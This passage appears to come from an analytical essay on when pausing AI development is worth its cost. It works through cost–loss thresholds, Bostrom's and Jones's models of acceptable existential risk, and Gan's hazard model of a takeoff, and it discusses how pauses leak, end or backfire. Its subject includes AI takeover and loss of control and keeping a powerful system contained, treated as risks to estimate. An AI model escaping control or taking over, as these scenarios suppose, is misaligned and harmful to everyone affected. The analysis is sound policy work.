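As *V* grows, the credence needed to justify a pause shrinks towards zero. Herzog calculates that with *V* at $72 quadrillion, a 0.001% risk of catastrophe has an expected cost of $720 billion, so he recommends any safety measures that cost less than that. If *V* were a thousand times larger, the same risk would justify giving up more than six years of world output.

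Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. A government with a threshold of one in a million would pause on a rumour and stay paused even after the best possible news, because no realistic evidence could lower its estimate of the risk below that threshold. The same argument would stop any research for which somebody could describe a route to extinction. It could also be used to argue against a pause, since a pause might itself cause a catastrophe, such as a war over hidden data centers. When *V* is immense, the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can tell. Philosophers call such problems "Pascal's mugging".

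One reply is that utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. For example, a loss of *x* years of output could count as

$$D(x)=\frac{x}{1+x/20}$$

Small losses then count almost in full, and no loss can count for more than 20. A one-year pause at the middle cost is justified only if the credence in disaster is at least 0.35%, however large *V* becomes. This keeps the threshold from falling to zero, but it also implies some odd choices. At $9 million a life, the death of everyone is a loss of 650 years' output, which counts as 19.4, and the death of a tenth of humanity is a loss of 65 years' output, which counts as 15.3. A person with this utility function would prefer a 75% chance that everyone dies, which counts as 14.6, to the certain death of a tenth. A higher bound would make such choices less extreme but would bring back the tiny thresholds.

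A cruder approach is to cap *V* at a fixed amount, such as five years' output. The cap is hard to defend as a claim about what humanity is worth, but it works better as a test. If a pause is still worthwhile under the cap, the argument for it doesn't depend on immense stakes. With a five-year cap, a pause is justified only if the credence in disaster is at least 1.4%. A person with a 20% credence in a takeoff and a *q* of 10% has a credence in disaster of 2%, which is enough. Someone with a credence of 0.12%, the sceptics' figure, would need *V* to be at least 58 years' output. The objection therefore counts against arguments that rely on tiny credences, but many advocates of a pause hold larger ones.

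Gan reports risk and the value of AI services separately, which leaves users of his model to judge *V* themselves. In one of his scenarios, a policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. A regulator who adopts that policy to reduce the risk implicitly judges that avoiding a catastrophe is worth at least 13/67, or about 19%, of the value of those services.

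A short pause can be worthwhile even if success would be as good as failure would be bad, despite the objection that these two immense values cancel. Suppose a takeoff has begun, and success would gain *V* while a catastrophe would lose *V*. If the probability of catastrophe without a pause is *q*, the expected gain from continuing is (1 − *q*)*V* − *qV*, or (1 − 2*q*)*V*. A pause that gave up the benefits permanently would be right only if *q* exceeded 50%. But a one-year pause that prevented the catastrophe and only postponed the benefits would keep about 95% of their value at a 5% discount rate, so it would be the better choice whenever *q* exceeded 2.4%.

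Large benefits are therefore a powerful argument against a ban and a much weaker one against a short delay. Once *q* is above about 5%, larger benefits even strengthen the case for a pause that works, because a catastrophe would destroy them too. The calculation is also generous to the critics in assuming that every takeoff without a catastrophe is a triumph. Another commenter on Hanania's article argues that in many of the futures where people survive, AI never becomes superhuman, so the great benefits don't arrive either. (For people who might die while waiting for better medicine, a delay is a permanent loss. The next section returns to them.)

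### A range for the loss

These three estimates of *L* cover only loss of control, because the losses from misuse and concentrated power are too hard to estimate. Choosing the inputs again requires judgment.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe (*q*) | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Value lost (*V*), in years of world output | 5 | 20 | 650 |
| **Expected loss (*L*), in years of world output** | **0.25** | **4** | **490** |

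The low *q* is the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for 2050 with rapid progress, and the low *V* is close to the value Stix and colleagues assign to extinction. The middle *q* is within the range the adjusted forecasts and surveys suggest, and the middle *V* is the discounted value of all future output. The high column combines the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure with Herzog's upper bound.

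The high estimate of *L* is about 2,000 times the low one, a much wider gap than for the cost of a pause. Most of the gap comes from *V*, which varies 130-fold, while *q* varies only 15-fold. How people value a catastrophe can therefore matter more than *q*, which is what they mainly argue about. If *L* were far enough below the low estimate, no pause would be worthwhile. For example, with a *q* of 1% and a *V* of five years' output, *L* is 5% of a year's output. That is less than the middle estimate of what a pause costs, so a one-year pause would not be worthwhile even if a takeoff had certainly begun.

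## How moral assumptions change the ratio

The loss *V* depends on facts and on value judgments about whose lives count and how much extra years are worth to people who already expect many. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of a takeoff, its dangers and how much safer a pause would make it, and still disagree about whether to pause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked through both ends of the range of moral assumptions in two papers published 23 years apart.

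### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an argument against delay. If people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, every second of delay would mean losing the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. It therefore seems that a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should favor the fastest possible technological progress.

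Bostrom, by contrast, argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny share of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The figure follows if the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, since 1% of a billion is 10 million.

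On this view, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. Almost any credence in a takeoff is high enough to justify pausing, if a pause would help at all. But a threshold this low brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

The argument also works only if the discount rate is close to zero. At the 5% rate used above, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about ten weeks.

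### Counting only people now alive

Many people hold a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, not because it prevents future ones. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view must weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before better technology arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he quantifies that choice. He counts only people alive today and leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist, to later work. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

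His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for the quality of a year of life before and after, and have nothing to do with the *q* used earlier for the risk of catastrophe. Someone with a constant yearly chance of death *m* can expect to live another 1/*m* years, so launching gives more quality-adjusted life when

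$$(1-x)\,\frac{q_1}{m_1} > \frac{q_0}{m_0}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. If medicine after a launch kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, the average person could expect about 1,400 more years. If quality of life stayed the same, the limit on *x* would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If a launch extended the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If quality of life also doubled, the two limits would rise to 99% and 67%.

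The 97% threshold applies to a permanent ban, because the model's only alternative to launching is to give up superintelligence forever. A one-year pause needs a separate calculation. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, giving people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. A pause would lower the risk to 19%, but about 2.5% of people would die during it. The average would fall to 1,107 years, so on this view the pause is a mistake. Given the same facts, Bostrom's 2003 reasoning implies that the one-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth waiting 10 million years for.

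To break even, the pause would have to cut the risk by about two percentage points. This is the cost–loss ratio, the roughly 27 years of life expectancy each living person would lose to the pause divided by the roughly 1,400 they would lose in a catastrophe. If success would extend life only to 60 years, the break-even reduction would be only a third of a point. People who count only the living should therefore be more willing to pause if they expect less from medicine after a takeoff. Ordinary medical progress would also lower the break-even reduction. If people already had 80 years left, it would be just under one point, and the pause in the example would become worthwhile.

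### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model lets the decision maker choose any launch date. While everyone waits, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If *r* is the continuous rate of that decline, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If the risk is already below *P*\*, launching at once is optimal in the model. If the risk is above *P*\*, another year of research saves more expected life than people lose by dying during that year. The table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 50%.

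| Yearly reduction in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Without discounting, delays are longest when research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting gains almost nothing if research is very slow, and most of the work is soon done if it is very fast.

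Discounting lengthens the delay in the second column because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future and count for less, while death in a failed launch would come soon. When life after a launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the delay, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. If life is twice as good and risk falls by 10% a year, discounting at 3% shortens the best delay from 9.2 years to 6.7.

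A better quality of life after launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point. If the risk of death from the launch falls by 10% a year, someone with a 3% discount rate should launch immediately only if that risk starts below 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. If the risk starts at 50%, she should wait 3.6 years, because people killed by the launch would get none of the benefit.

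Extra years may also be worth less to people who already expect many. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He models this with a utility curve whose curvature comes from studies of health decisions, so that twice as many years are only about 1.7 times as valuable. With the same 10% progress, this lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to about 8.4.

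The paper has a reputation for favouring speed, but anyone who accepts a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress gets a recommendation to wait for most of a decade. With a 20% risk and no discounting, the best delay is eight months, and with a 10% risk there is none. The result therefore depends on how dangerous a launch would be today and how quickly research makes it safer, as well as on who counts. (Bostrom's fuller models, in which safety research speeds up once the system exists and tests guide the launch, belong with later sections, as do differences between old and young.)

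### Richer lives and longer lives

Superintelligence could make people richer as well as longer-lived. Jones asks how much risk of extinction this wealth would justify. Let *g* be the yearly growth in consumption from running an advanced AI, *δ* the yearly risk that it kills everyone, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of running the AI gains *g* and risks losing *δv*, so it is worthwhile as long as

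$$v < \frac{g}{\delta}$$

In the United States today, *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is about 6. With growth of 10% and a hypothetical risk of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

How long people should run the AI depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter *γ*. At *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, without limit. People should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. At *γ* = 2, satisfaction has a ceiling that Americans are already fairly close to, so people should run the AI for only four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, people at either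 value should stop at once.

In a second model, Jones lets people choose between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it, with a single risk of extinction at the start. He finds the highest risk worth taking:

| *γ* | Consumption grows 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

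When satisfaction has a ceiling, even infinite consumption adds little for people already close to it, but they lose their whole lives if the gamble fails. The gain from longer lives doesn't have this limit. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which about doubles the satisfaction in a good life. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as "in the same units", since both change the chance of being alive.

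Unlike Bostrom's 2026 paper, Jones's model counts future generations, but giving them more weight by lowering the discount rate doesn't always reduce the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, it reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

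That 91% limit, like Bostrom's 97%, applies to giving up AI permanently, not to a short delay. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer reduce the risk, and only then apply his calculations.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds a six-month pause to Jones's first model. The AI would bring 30% annual growth and a 1% annual risk, which the pause lowers by a twentieth or a tenth. In the cases Houlden tries, the pause raises welfare only if utility curves relatively little and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by a tenth. The largest gain is 3.3% of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%. The pause helps least when utility curves sharply, because sharply curved utility makes people so cautious that they would run the AI only briefly anyway, and making each year of it safer then protects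 them from less danger.

### What the living would pay

People who care only about the living may still want to spend heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to invest in making it less dangerous. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth more than a year's GDP per head. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

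Money can't remove all of the risk, so the model must also include an estimate of how much spending reduces it. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending could eliminate at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When he varies the assumptions at random, with risks between 0 and 2%, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP. Spending very little is right mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. However, the effectiveness figures are guesses, and nobody has shown that safety research could absorb that much money.

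At the middle estimate above, a one-year pause costs 7% of a year's output, or about $6,000 for each American. At the same $10 million a life, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts each person's risk of death by at least 0.06 percentage points. Bostrom's assumptions required a cut of two points, over 30 times as much, although both calculations count only people now alive. They differ because Bostrom assumes that people who die during the delay might otherwise have lived for centuries, while the $6,000 covers only ordinary economic and medical losses. For someone with a person-affecting view, the main questions about a pause are therefore how likely AI is to extend life that far and whether anything else could.

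### Objections to leaving out the future

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out most of what is at stake. He calls its explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by saying they merely follow from the person-affecting view. Häggström argues that a philosopher is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the second.

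Philosophers often analyse one moral view at a time, and Bostrom says in his title and again near the start that he is doing so. He also writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But he sums up his findings in a practical slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which readers will probably remember better than the caveat.

Häggström's second objection applies even if only living people count, because many of them care about what happens after they die. Bostrom discusses concern for others and expects it to roughly cancel out, since the old care about the young and the young about the old. That reasoning works for living relatives, but not for a wish that humanity should continue. The strength of this wish is disputed. Governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, but they also plan centuries ahead when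 they regulate nuclear waste. Both facts are consistent with people giving the future some weight, though much less than they give themselves.

Häggström adds that an average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey result, but if it is right, the curvature in Bostrom's model is far too mild. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A cost–loss calculation leaves out consent because it adds up costs regardless of who agreed to bear them. But requiring consent would not necessarily favour delay, because people who are dying now might object to a pause they had no say in.

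Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. A procedure that killed 97% of people, chosen by lottery, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years. That is slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so the procedure would be worth carrying out under the simple model. Nearly everyone would find the procedure monstrous. Yet a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone gives each person the same prospects, and anyone who cares about the future would consider it worse, because the lottery leaves survivors who could rebuild.

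Defenders of the model reply that it shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. They add that killing people by lottery may be worse than letting a technology go ahead, even with the same expected deaths, and that the lottery gives some people centuries of life and others nothing. The first reply is a fair defense of the 97% figure, but the objection also applies to the timing model, which recommends a launch at a 19% risk in the case with 10% progress and no discounting. A lottery that killed 19% of people to benefit the rest would still horrify most of us. The distinction between killing and letting happen may excuse a government that fails to stop a launch, but it is a weaker excuse for the company that launches. Jones concedes that his own model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and that the many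 people who think extinction is worse would set lower limits on acceptable risk.

Even modest concern for the future makes the wait much longer. In the same case, where the risk starts at 50%, people who think only of themselves should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

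## Pauses that leak, end or backfire

The simplest model assumes that a pause averts the whole loss. A real pause would avert less, because rivals may keep developing AI and the pause will eventually end. A badly designed pause could also add dangers. Similarly, a grower who heats the orchard may still lose some of the fruit, so the weather models include only the protectable part of the loss.

### The threshold for partial protection

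Let *e*, the effectiveness of a pause, be the fraction of the loss *L* that it averts. If a takeoff has begun, a pause then costs *C* and leaves a loss of (1 − *e*)*L*. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

$$C + p(1-e)L < pL$$

The unavoidable loss, *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, is on both sides and cancels, which leaves *C* < *peL*. The threshold is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{C}{eL}$$

If a pause averts only half of the loss, the credence needed to justify it doubles. The table shows the thresholds for a one-year pause that costs 7% of a year's world output, using the middle and low estimates of *L* from above.

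| Effectiveness (*e*) | Threshold if *L* is 4 years' output | Threshold if *L* is 0.25 years' output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75% | 28% |
| 0.47 | 3.7% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 7% | Never pause |
| 0.1 | 17.5% | Never pause |

"Never pause" means that *C* is larger than *eL*, so no credence justifies a pause. With the low estimate of *L*, this happens when *e* is below 28%.

If a pause adds danger, *e* is negative, and the more confident someone is that a takeoff has begun, the more she should be willing to give up to prevent the pause. With a positive *C*, no credence justifies such a pause. The formula can mislead here because it gives a negative threshold, which every credence exceeds. Dividing an inequality by a negative number flips its direction, so a credence would have to fall below that threshold to justify pausing.

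Effectiveness can also be written in terms of risk. Let *q*₀ be the probability that a takeoff ends in catastrophe without a pause, and *q*₁ the probability with one. (These are not the quality-of-life weights in Bostrom's formula.) Then *e* is (*q*₀ − *q*₁)/*q*₀, and since *L* is *q*₀*V*, the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{C}{(q_0-q_1)\,V}$$

The threshold depends on how many percentage points the pause cuts from the risk. A pause that lowers the risk from 75% to 65% averts only 13% of the expected loss, but it is worth as much as a perfect pause that lowers the risk from 10% to zero. People who think a takeoff would be very dangerous can therefore accept a leaky pause. But *q*₁ must include the danger after the pause ends and any danger from developers who never paused.

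### From 75 percent to 40

In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk of takeover is 75% at full speed and around 40% under regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China, so effectiveness is 35/75, or about 0.47. If a pause achieved the same reduction at a cost of 7% of a year's output, and a catastrophe would cost 20 years' output, the threshold would be 0.07/(0.35 × 20), or 1%. With the five-year cap on *V*, it would be 4%.

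However, the example describes a different policy, in which independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company and the government would limit that risk to an average of roughly 1% a month. Companies could keep advancing whenever they could show that doing so was safe enough. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would produce the same fall to 40%. The figure of 0.47 is therefore an assumption about pauses, based on illustrative numbers.

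### Where a pause leaks

The most obvious leak is a rival that doesn't pause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one reaches the dangerous stage during the pause and goes through a takeoff with the same 75% risk. If the risk is otherwise 40%, the average is 57.5%, and *e* falls from 0.47 to 0.23. A higher chance of being overtaken by such a rival brings *e* closer to zero but can't make it negative. If the rival is more careless and its takeoff carries a 95% risk, *e* turns negative, meaning the pause does more harm than good, once the chance of being overtaken exceeds about 64%.

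The AI Futures Project suggests that China might adopt similar rules for its own safety. If it didn't, the United States could resume development before losing its lead, which would limit the leak but also the length of the pause.

Companies could also keep preparing for the next model while technically obeying a pause. If a rule required all computing power to serve outside customers, a company could pay another firm to generate training data and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban both such purchases and training on customers' data, and would give auditors extensive access to the companies. An international pause would also have to account for "dark compute", chips that no inspector knows about or can monitor.

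A limit on chips gradually becomes less strict even if everyone obeys it, because researchers can still find more efficient algorithms that do more with the same chips. Better enforcement would not fix this, but the government could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

### What a pause leaves behind

A pause that works perfectly while it lasts may still avert very little. If developers resume from the same point with the same methods, a one-year pause just delays the same takeoff by a year. At a 5% discount rate, a catastrophe postponed by a year counts for about 5% less, so *e* is about 0.05. With the middle estimate of *L*, the threshold is 35%, and subtracting any benefits of takeoff that the pause also postpones would raise it further.

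Any larger benefit must come from what people learn or build during the pause. Researchers could find ways to control the next models, companies could secure their data centers against theft, and regulators could gain experience with inspections. The AI Futures Project argues that an early pause would also set a precedent for later ones. The rebound from stored-up chips and data would offset some of these gains.

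### Danger from running a model and from advancing it

Gan's model works out how the benefit depends on learning. It follows a company through the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff. The company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. Let *F* be the capability of its best model, from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. *Ḟ* is the speed at which *F* rises, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard, or the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already, is

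$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term, *h*, is the danger of running a model at that level, which Gan calls state hazard. It adds up as long as the model is in use. The second term is step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Its total depends on how far capability rises, not how long the rise takes. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves them.

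A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. Going slower without learning anything leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. A slower takeoff is therefore safer in this model only if the extra time produces enough knowledge to offset the added state hazard.

If the total hazard over the takeoff is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is the constant 2.718, not effectiveness. A 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. In the basic scenario, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months of research before any further development would leave 36% of the original hazard, or 0.493. Running the existing model during those months adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe to 40%.

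The timing matters because each extra month of pause reduces later hazard but adds the hazard of running the current model for another month. The reduction is the hazard still to come multiplied by the share of it that the month's research removes. At the start of the takeoff, the reduction is about 0.119 and the added hazard is 0.002. By month 16 the added hazard is greater, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

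The company's use of its computing power matters even more. Gan compares 12-month pauses under different assumptions about safety research. Each pause starts at its best date, and computing power keeps growing. The table converts his results into effectiveness.

| Assumption about safety research | *e* if freed computing power goes to safety research | *e* if all computing power serves customers |
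|---|---|---|
| Basic scenario | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| A quarter as productive | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Half of the knowledge stops working as models advance | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The company still learns something about safety during a pause in which all computing power serves customers, because the model assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. This pause is also cheaper than the pause with safety research, but in the basic scenario it has the lower threshold only if it costs less than 22% as much.

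If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause that starts in month 15 raises the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 83%, so *e* is about −0.1. A pause at the very start lowers the risk to about 70% even without useful research, because the company has more computing power when it resumes and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. That result requires step hazard to rise only in proportion to speed. If one fast jump is more dangerous than several slow steps, the early pause could also backfire, as critics who worry about stored-up chips expect.

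### A ceiling and a deadline that conflict

Governments may want to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will not be delayed long enough for a rival to overtake. Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and allows a 12-month delay.

Running the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months. Researchers would have 30 months before the deadline, 18 from the takeoff and 12 from the delay.

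Whether 30 months is enough depends on safety productivity, which is how much danger a month of safety research removes. If it is below 57% of its value in the basic scenario, even devoting all computing power to safety for 30 months would not bring the final model under the ceiling, so no policy could keep both promises.

A government that kept only the ceiling could raise the total risk. This happens in Gan's simulation if safety productivity is a quarter of the assumed value. The ceiling then delays development by more than four years, and a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high hazard over a few months.

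Gan calls a policy that can keep both promises "learn-then-replay". For the first year, the company uses all of its computing power for safety research and leaves its models as they are. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have needed half of its computing power a year earlier now needs only an eighth. The company then follows its original development path exactly 12 months late and uses the other seven-eighths for safety research. This satisfies the ceiling and the deadline if safety productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor rules one out.

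With safety research at 69% productivity, this is the policy mentioned earlier that leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. The comparison understates the benefit because the 75% assumes fully productive research. Under the same assumption, learn-then-replay leaves a 2% risk.

Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but their loss over five years is only 13%, because computing power and model quality grow so fast in the scenario that most of the value comes after the takeoff ends. A milder version has 7.5 months of learning and then gives customers 39% of computing power. Customers lose 4.1% of five years' services, and the remaining risk is 8%, but it would exceed the ceiling if safety productivity were any lower than assumed.

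### How much the results depend on the inputs

These results are not evidence that a pause would work, because Gan chose the 8.3% monthly reduction in hazard so that a year's pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If a year's pause would achieve much less, safety productivity is lower than he assumed, and the figures of 8% and 2% are too optimistic. His other inputs are judgments too, and he says nobody has measured safety productivity in terms of hazard.

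The results also depend on other assumptions. If half of the safety knowledge stopped working as models advanced, the safety productivity that learn-then-replay needs would rise from 69% of the assumed value to slightly above it. If the takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, customers would lose 43% of five years' services. The model also assumes that the company obeys, that somebody can measure the monthly hazard, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard even to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two.

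Someone who thinks 75% is far too high could still use much of the analysis. When Gan reruns it with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and lowers the ceiling to match, the two productivity limits stay at 57% and 69%. A government therefore needs to know how fast safety research reduces the danger from AI, even if it thinks that danger is fairly low.

### The case for pausing late

Bostrom expects a short pause to be most valuable once the dangerous system exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He divides the time before deployment into phases. In Phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker models and have to guess which methods will work on later ones. Phase 2 begins when developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent. Researchers can then test that system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

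Progress is very rapid in the first weeks or months of Phase 2 and stays fast for about another year. It then slows to roughly its Phase 1 pace for several years, as researchers run out of easy problems, and eventually almost stops. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, he would also hurry through Phase 1 to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

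An example with invented numbers illustrates why waiting is most valuable in the early months of Phase 2. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the system first exists. Three months of testing lower it to 10%, another year to 6%, and a further year to 5.4%. If only living people count, as in Bostrom's other models, the first 15 months of waiting are worthwhile, because the risk falls by 14 points while about 3% of people die. The next year isn't, because the risk falls by only 0.6 points. The first 15 months avert 70% of the expected loss, but if 15 months in Phase 1 lowered the risk by 10% a year, they would avert only 12%.

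Gan's basic scenario leads to nearly the opposite advice, which is to pause at the start, partly because he assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage and that its results keep working on stronger models. If he assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and that half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time for a 12-month pause moves to month 9. Even then, waiting until month 9 lowers the risk of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

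The two models also differ in how dangerous the pause itself is. In Gan's model, the company keeps running its latest AI system, which is very dangerous late in the takeoff. In Bostrom's, the new system cannot cause the catastrophe until its launch, although he acknowledges that nearly finished systems might make war or biological attacks more likely. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can keep a powerful system contained while they study it.

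The moment for a late pause is also easy to miss. In Gan's scenario, half of the rise in capability and three-quarters of the danger come in the last three months. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has automated coding, developers may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Someone who doubts that a government would recognise the right moment and act within weeks has good reason to accept a pause somewhat too early.

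### How a badly made pause does harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some would only make the pause less effective. Regulation might produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms that do nothing to reduce the real risks, or development might move to less scrupulous countries.

Others could make *e* negative. If a pause exempted national security, work could shift to the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Countries that signed an agreement might secretly cheat, or go to war because they suspected each other of cheating. A system strong enough to enforce a pause might help a government become totalitarian. (The damage that a needless pause does to later warnings has its own section below.)

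A temporary pause could also become permanent, and that risk raises *C*. The earlier estimates put the cost of abandoning AI at 140% of a year's output and the cost of a one-year pause at 7%, so a 5% chance of permanence would roughly double the expected cost. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, since each time the date to resume arrives, they may prefer to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one developer or an international body controlled the timing.

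The pauses that best prevent development from continuing elsewhere are also the most likely to last too long. If the leading company pauses alone, its pause ends once a competitor catches up, but Bostrom puts any current lead at a few months at most. A government can impose a longer pause on every company in the country, with more risk of bureaucracy and military secrecy. A strictly enforced worldwide ban might never end, because development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom suggests a narrower agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

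He calls these dangers plausible but gives no probabilities for them, and several would come from campaigning for a pause even if no pause ever happened. Someone deciding on a particular pause has to estimate how likely it is to backfire and use the average *e*. If the pause has a 60% chance of averting 47% of the loss, a 25% chance of achieving nothing, and a 15% chance of increasing the loss by half, the average *e* is about 0.21, and with the middle estimates the threshold rises from 3.7% to about 8.5%. If the only possibilities were averting 47% of the loss and increasing it by half, the average *e* would fall to zero when the chance of backfiring reached about 48%.

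## A separate threshold for each response

A government that suspects a takeoff has options besides pausing AI development or letting it continue unchanged. It can make companies disclose more about their research, limit the computing power they use for it, or bar them from using new models in that research for some months. Each response has its own cost and effectiveness, and therefore its own threshold.

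### Where one response overtakes another

Suppose response *i* costs *C*ᵢ and averts a fraction *e*ᵢ of the loss *L*. Its expected cost is *C*ᵢ + *p*(1 − *e*ᵢ)*L*. A stronger response *j*, which costs more and averts more, is the better choice when

$$C_j + p(1-e_j)L < C_i + p(1-e_i)L$$

The term *pL* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$p > \frac{C_j-C_i}{(e_j-e_i)\,L}$$

The threshold is the extra cost divided by the extra loss averted. If *i* means doing nothing, the formula becomes *C*/(*eL*) again.

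The table applies it to three responses, using the middle estimate of *L*, four years' output. The pause has the same cost and effectiveness as in earlier examples, and the other figures are invented.

| Response | Cost (% of a year's output) | Effectiveness | Credence at which it overtakes the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – |
| Preparation | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Limit on research computing | 2 | 0.25 | 2.2% |
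| One-year pause | 7 | 0.47 | 5.7% |

The pause is better than doing nothing at credences above 3.7%. But someone with a credence of 4.5% should still choose the limit, which gives more than half of the pause's protection for less than a third of its cost. An argument that a pause is better than doing nothing therefore doesn't show that a pause is the best response.

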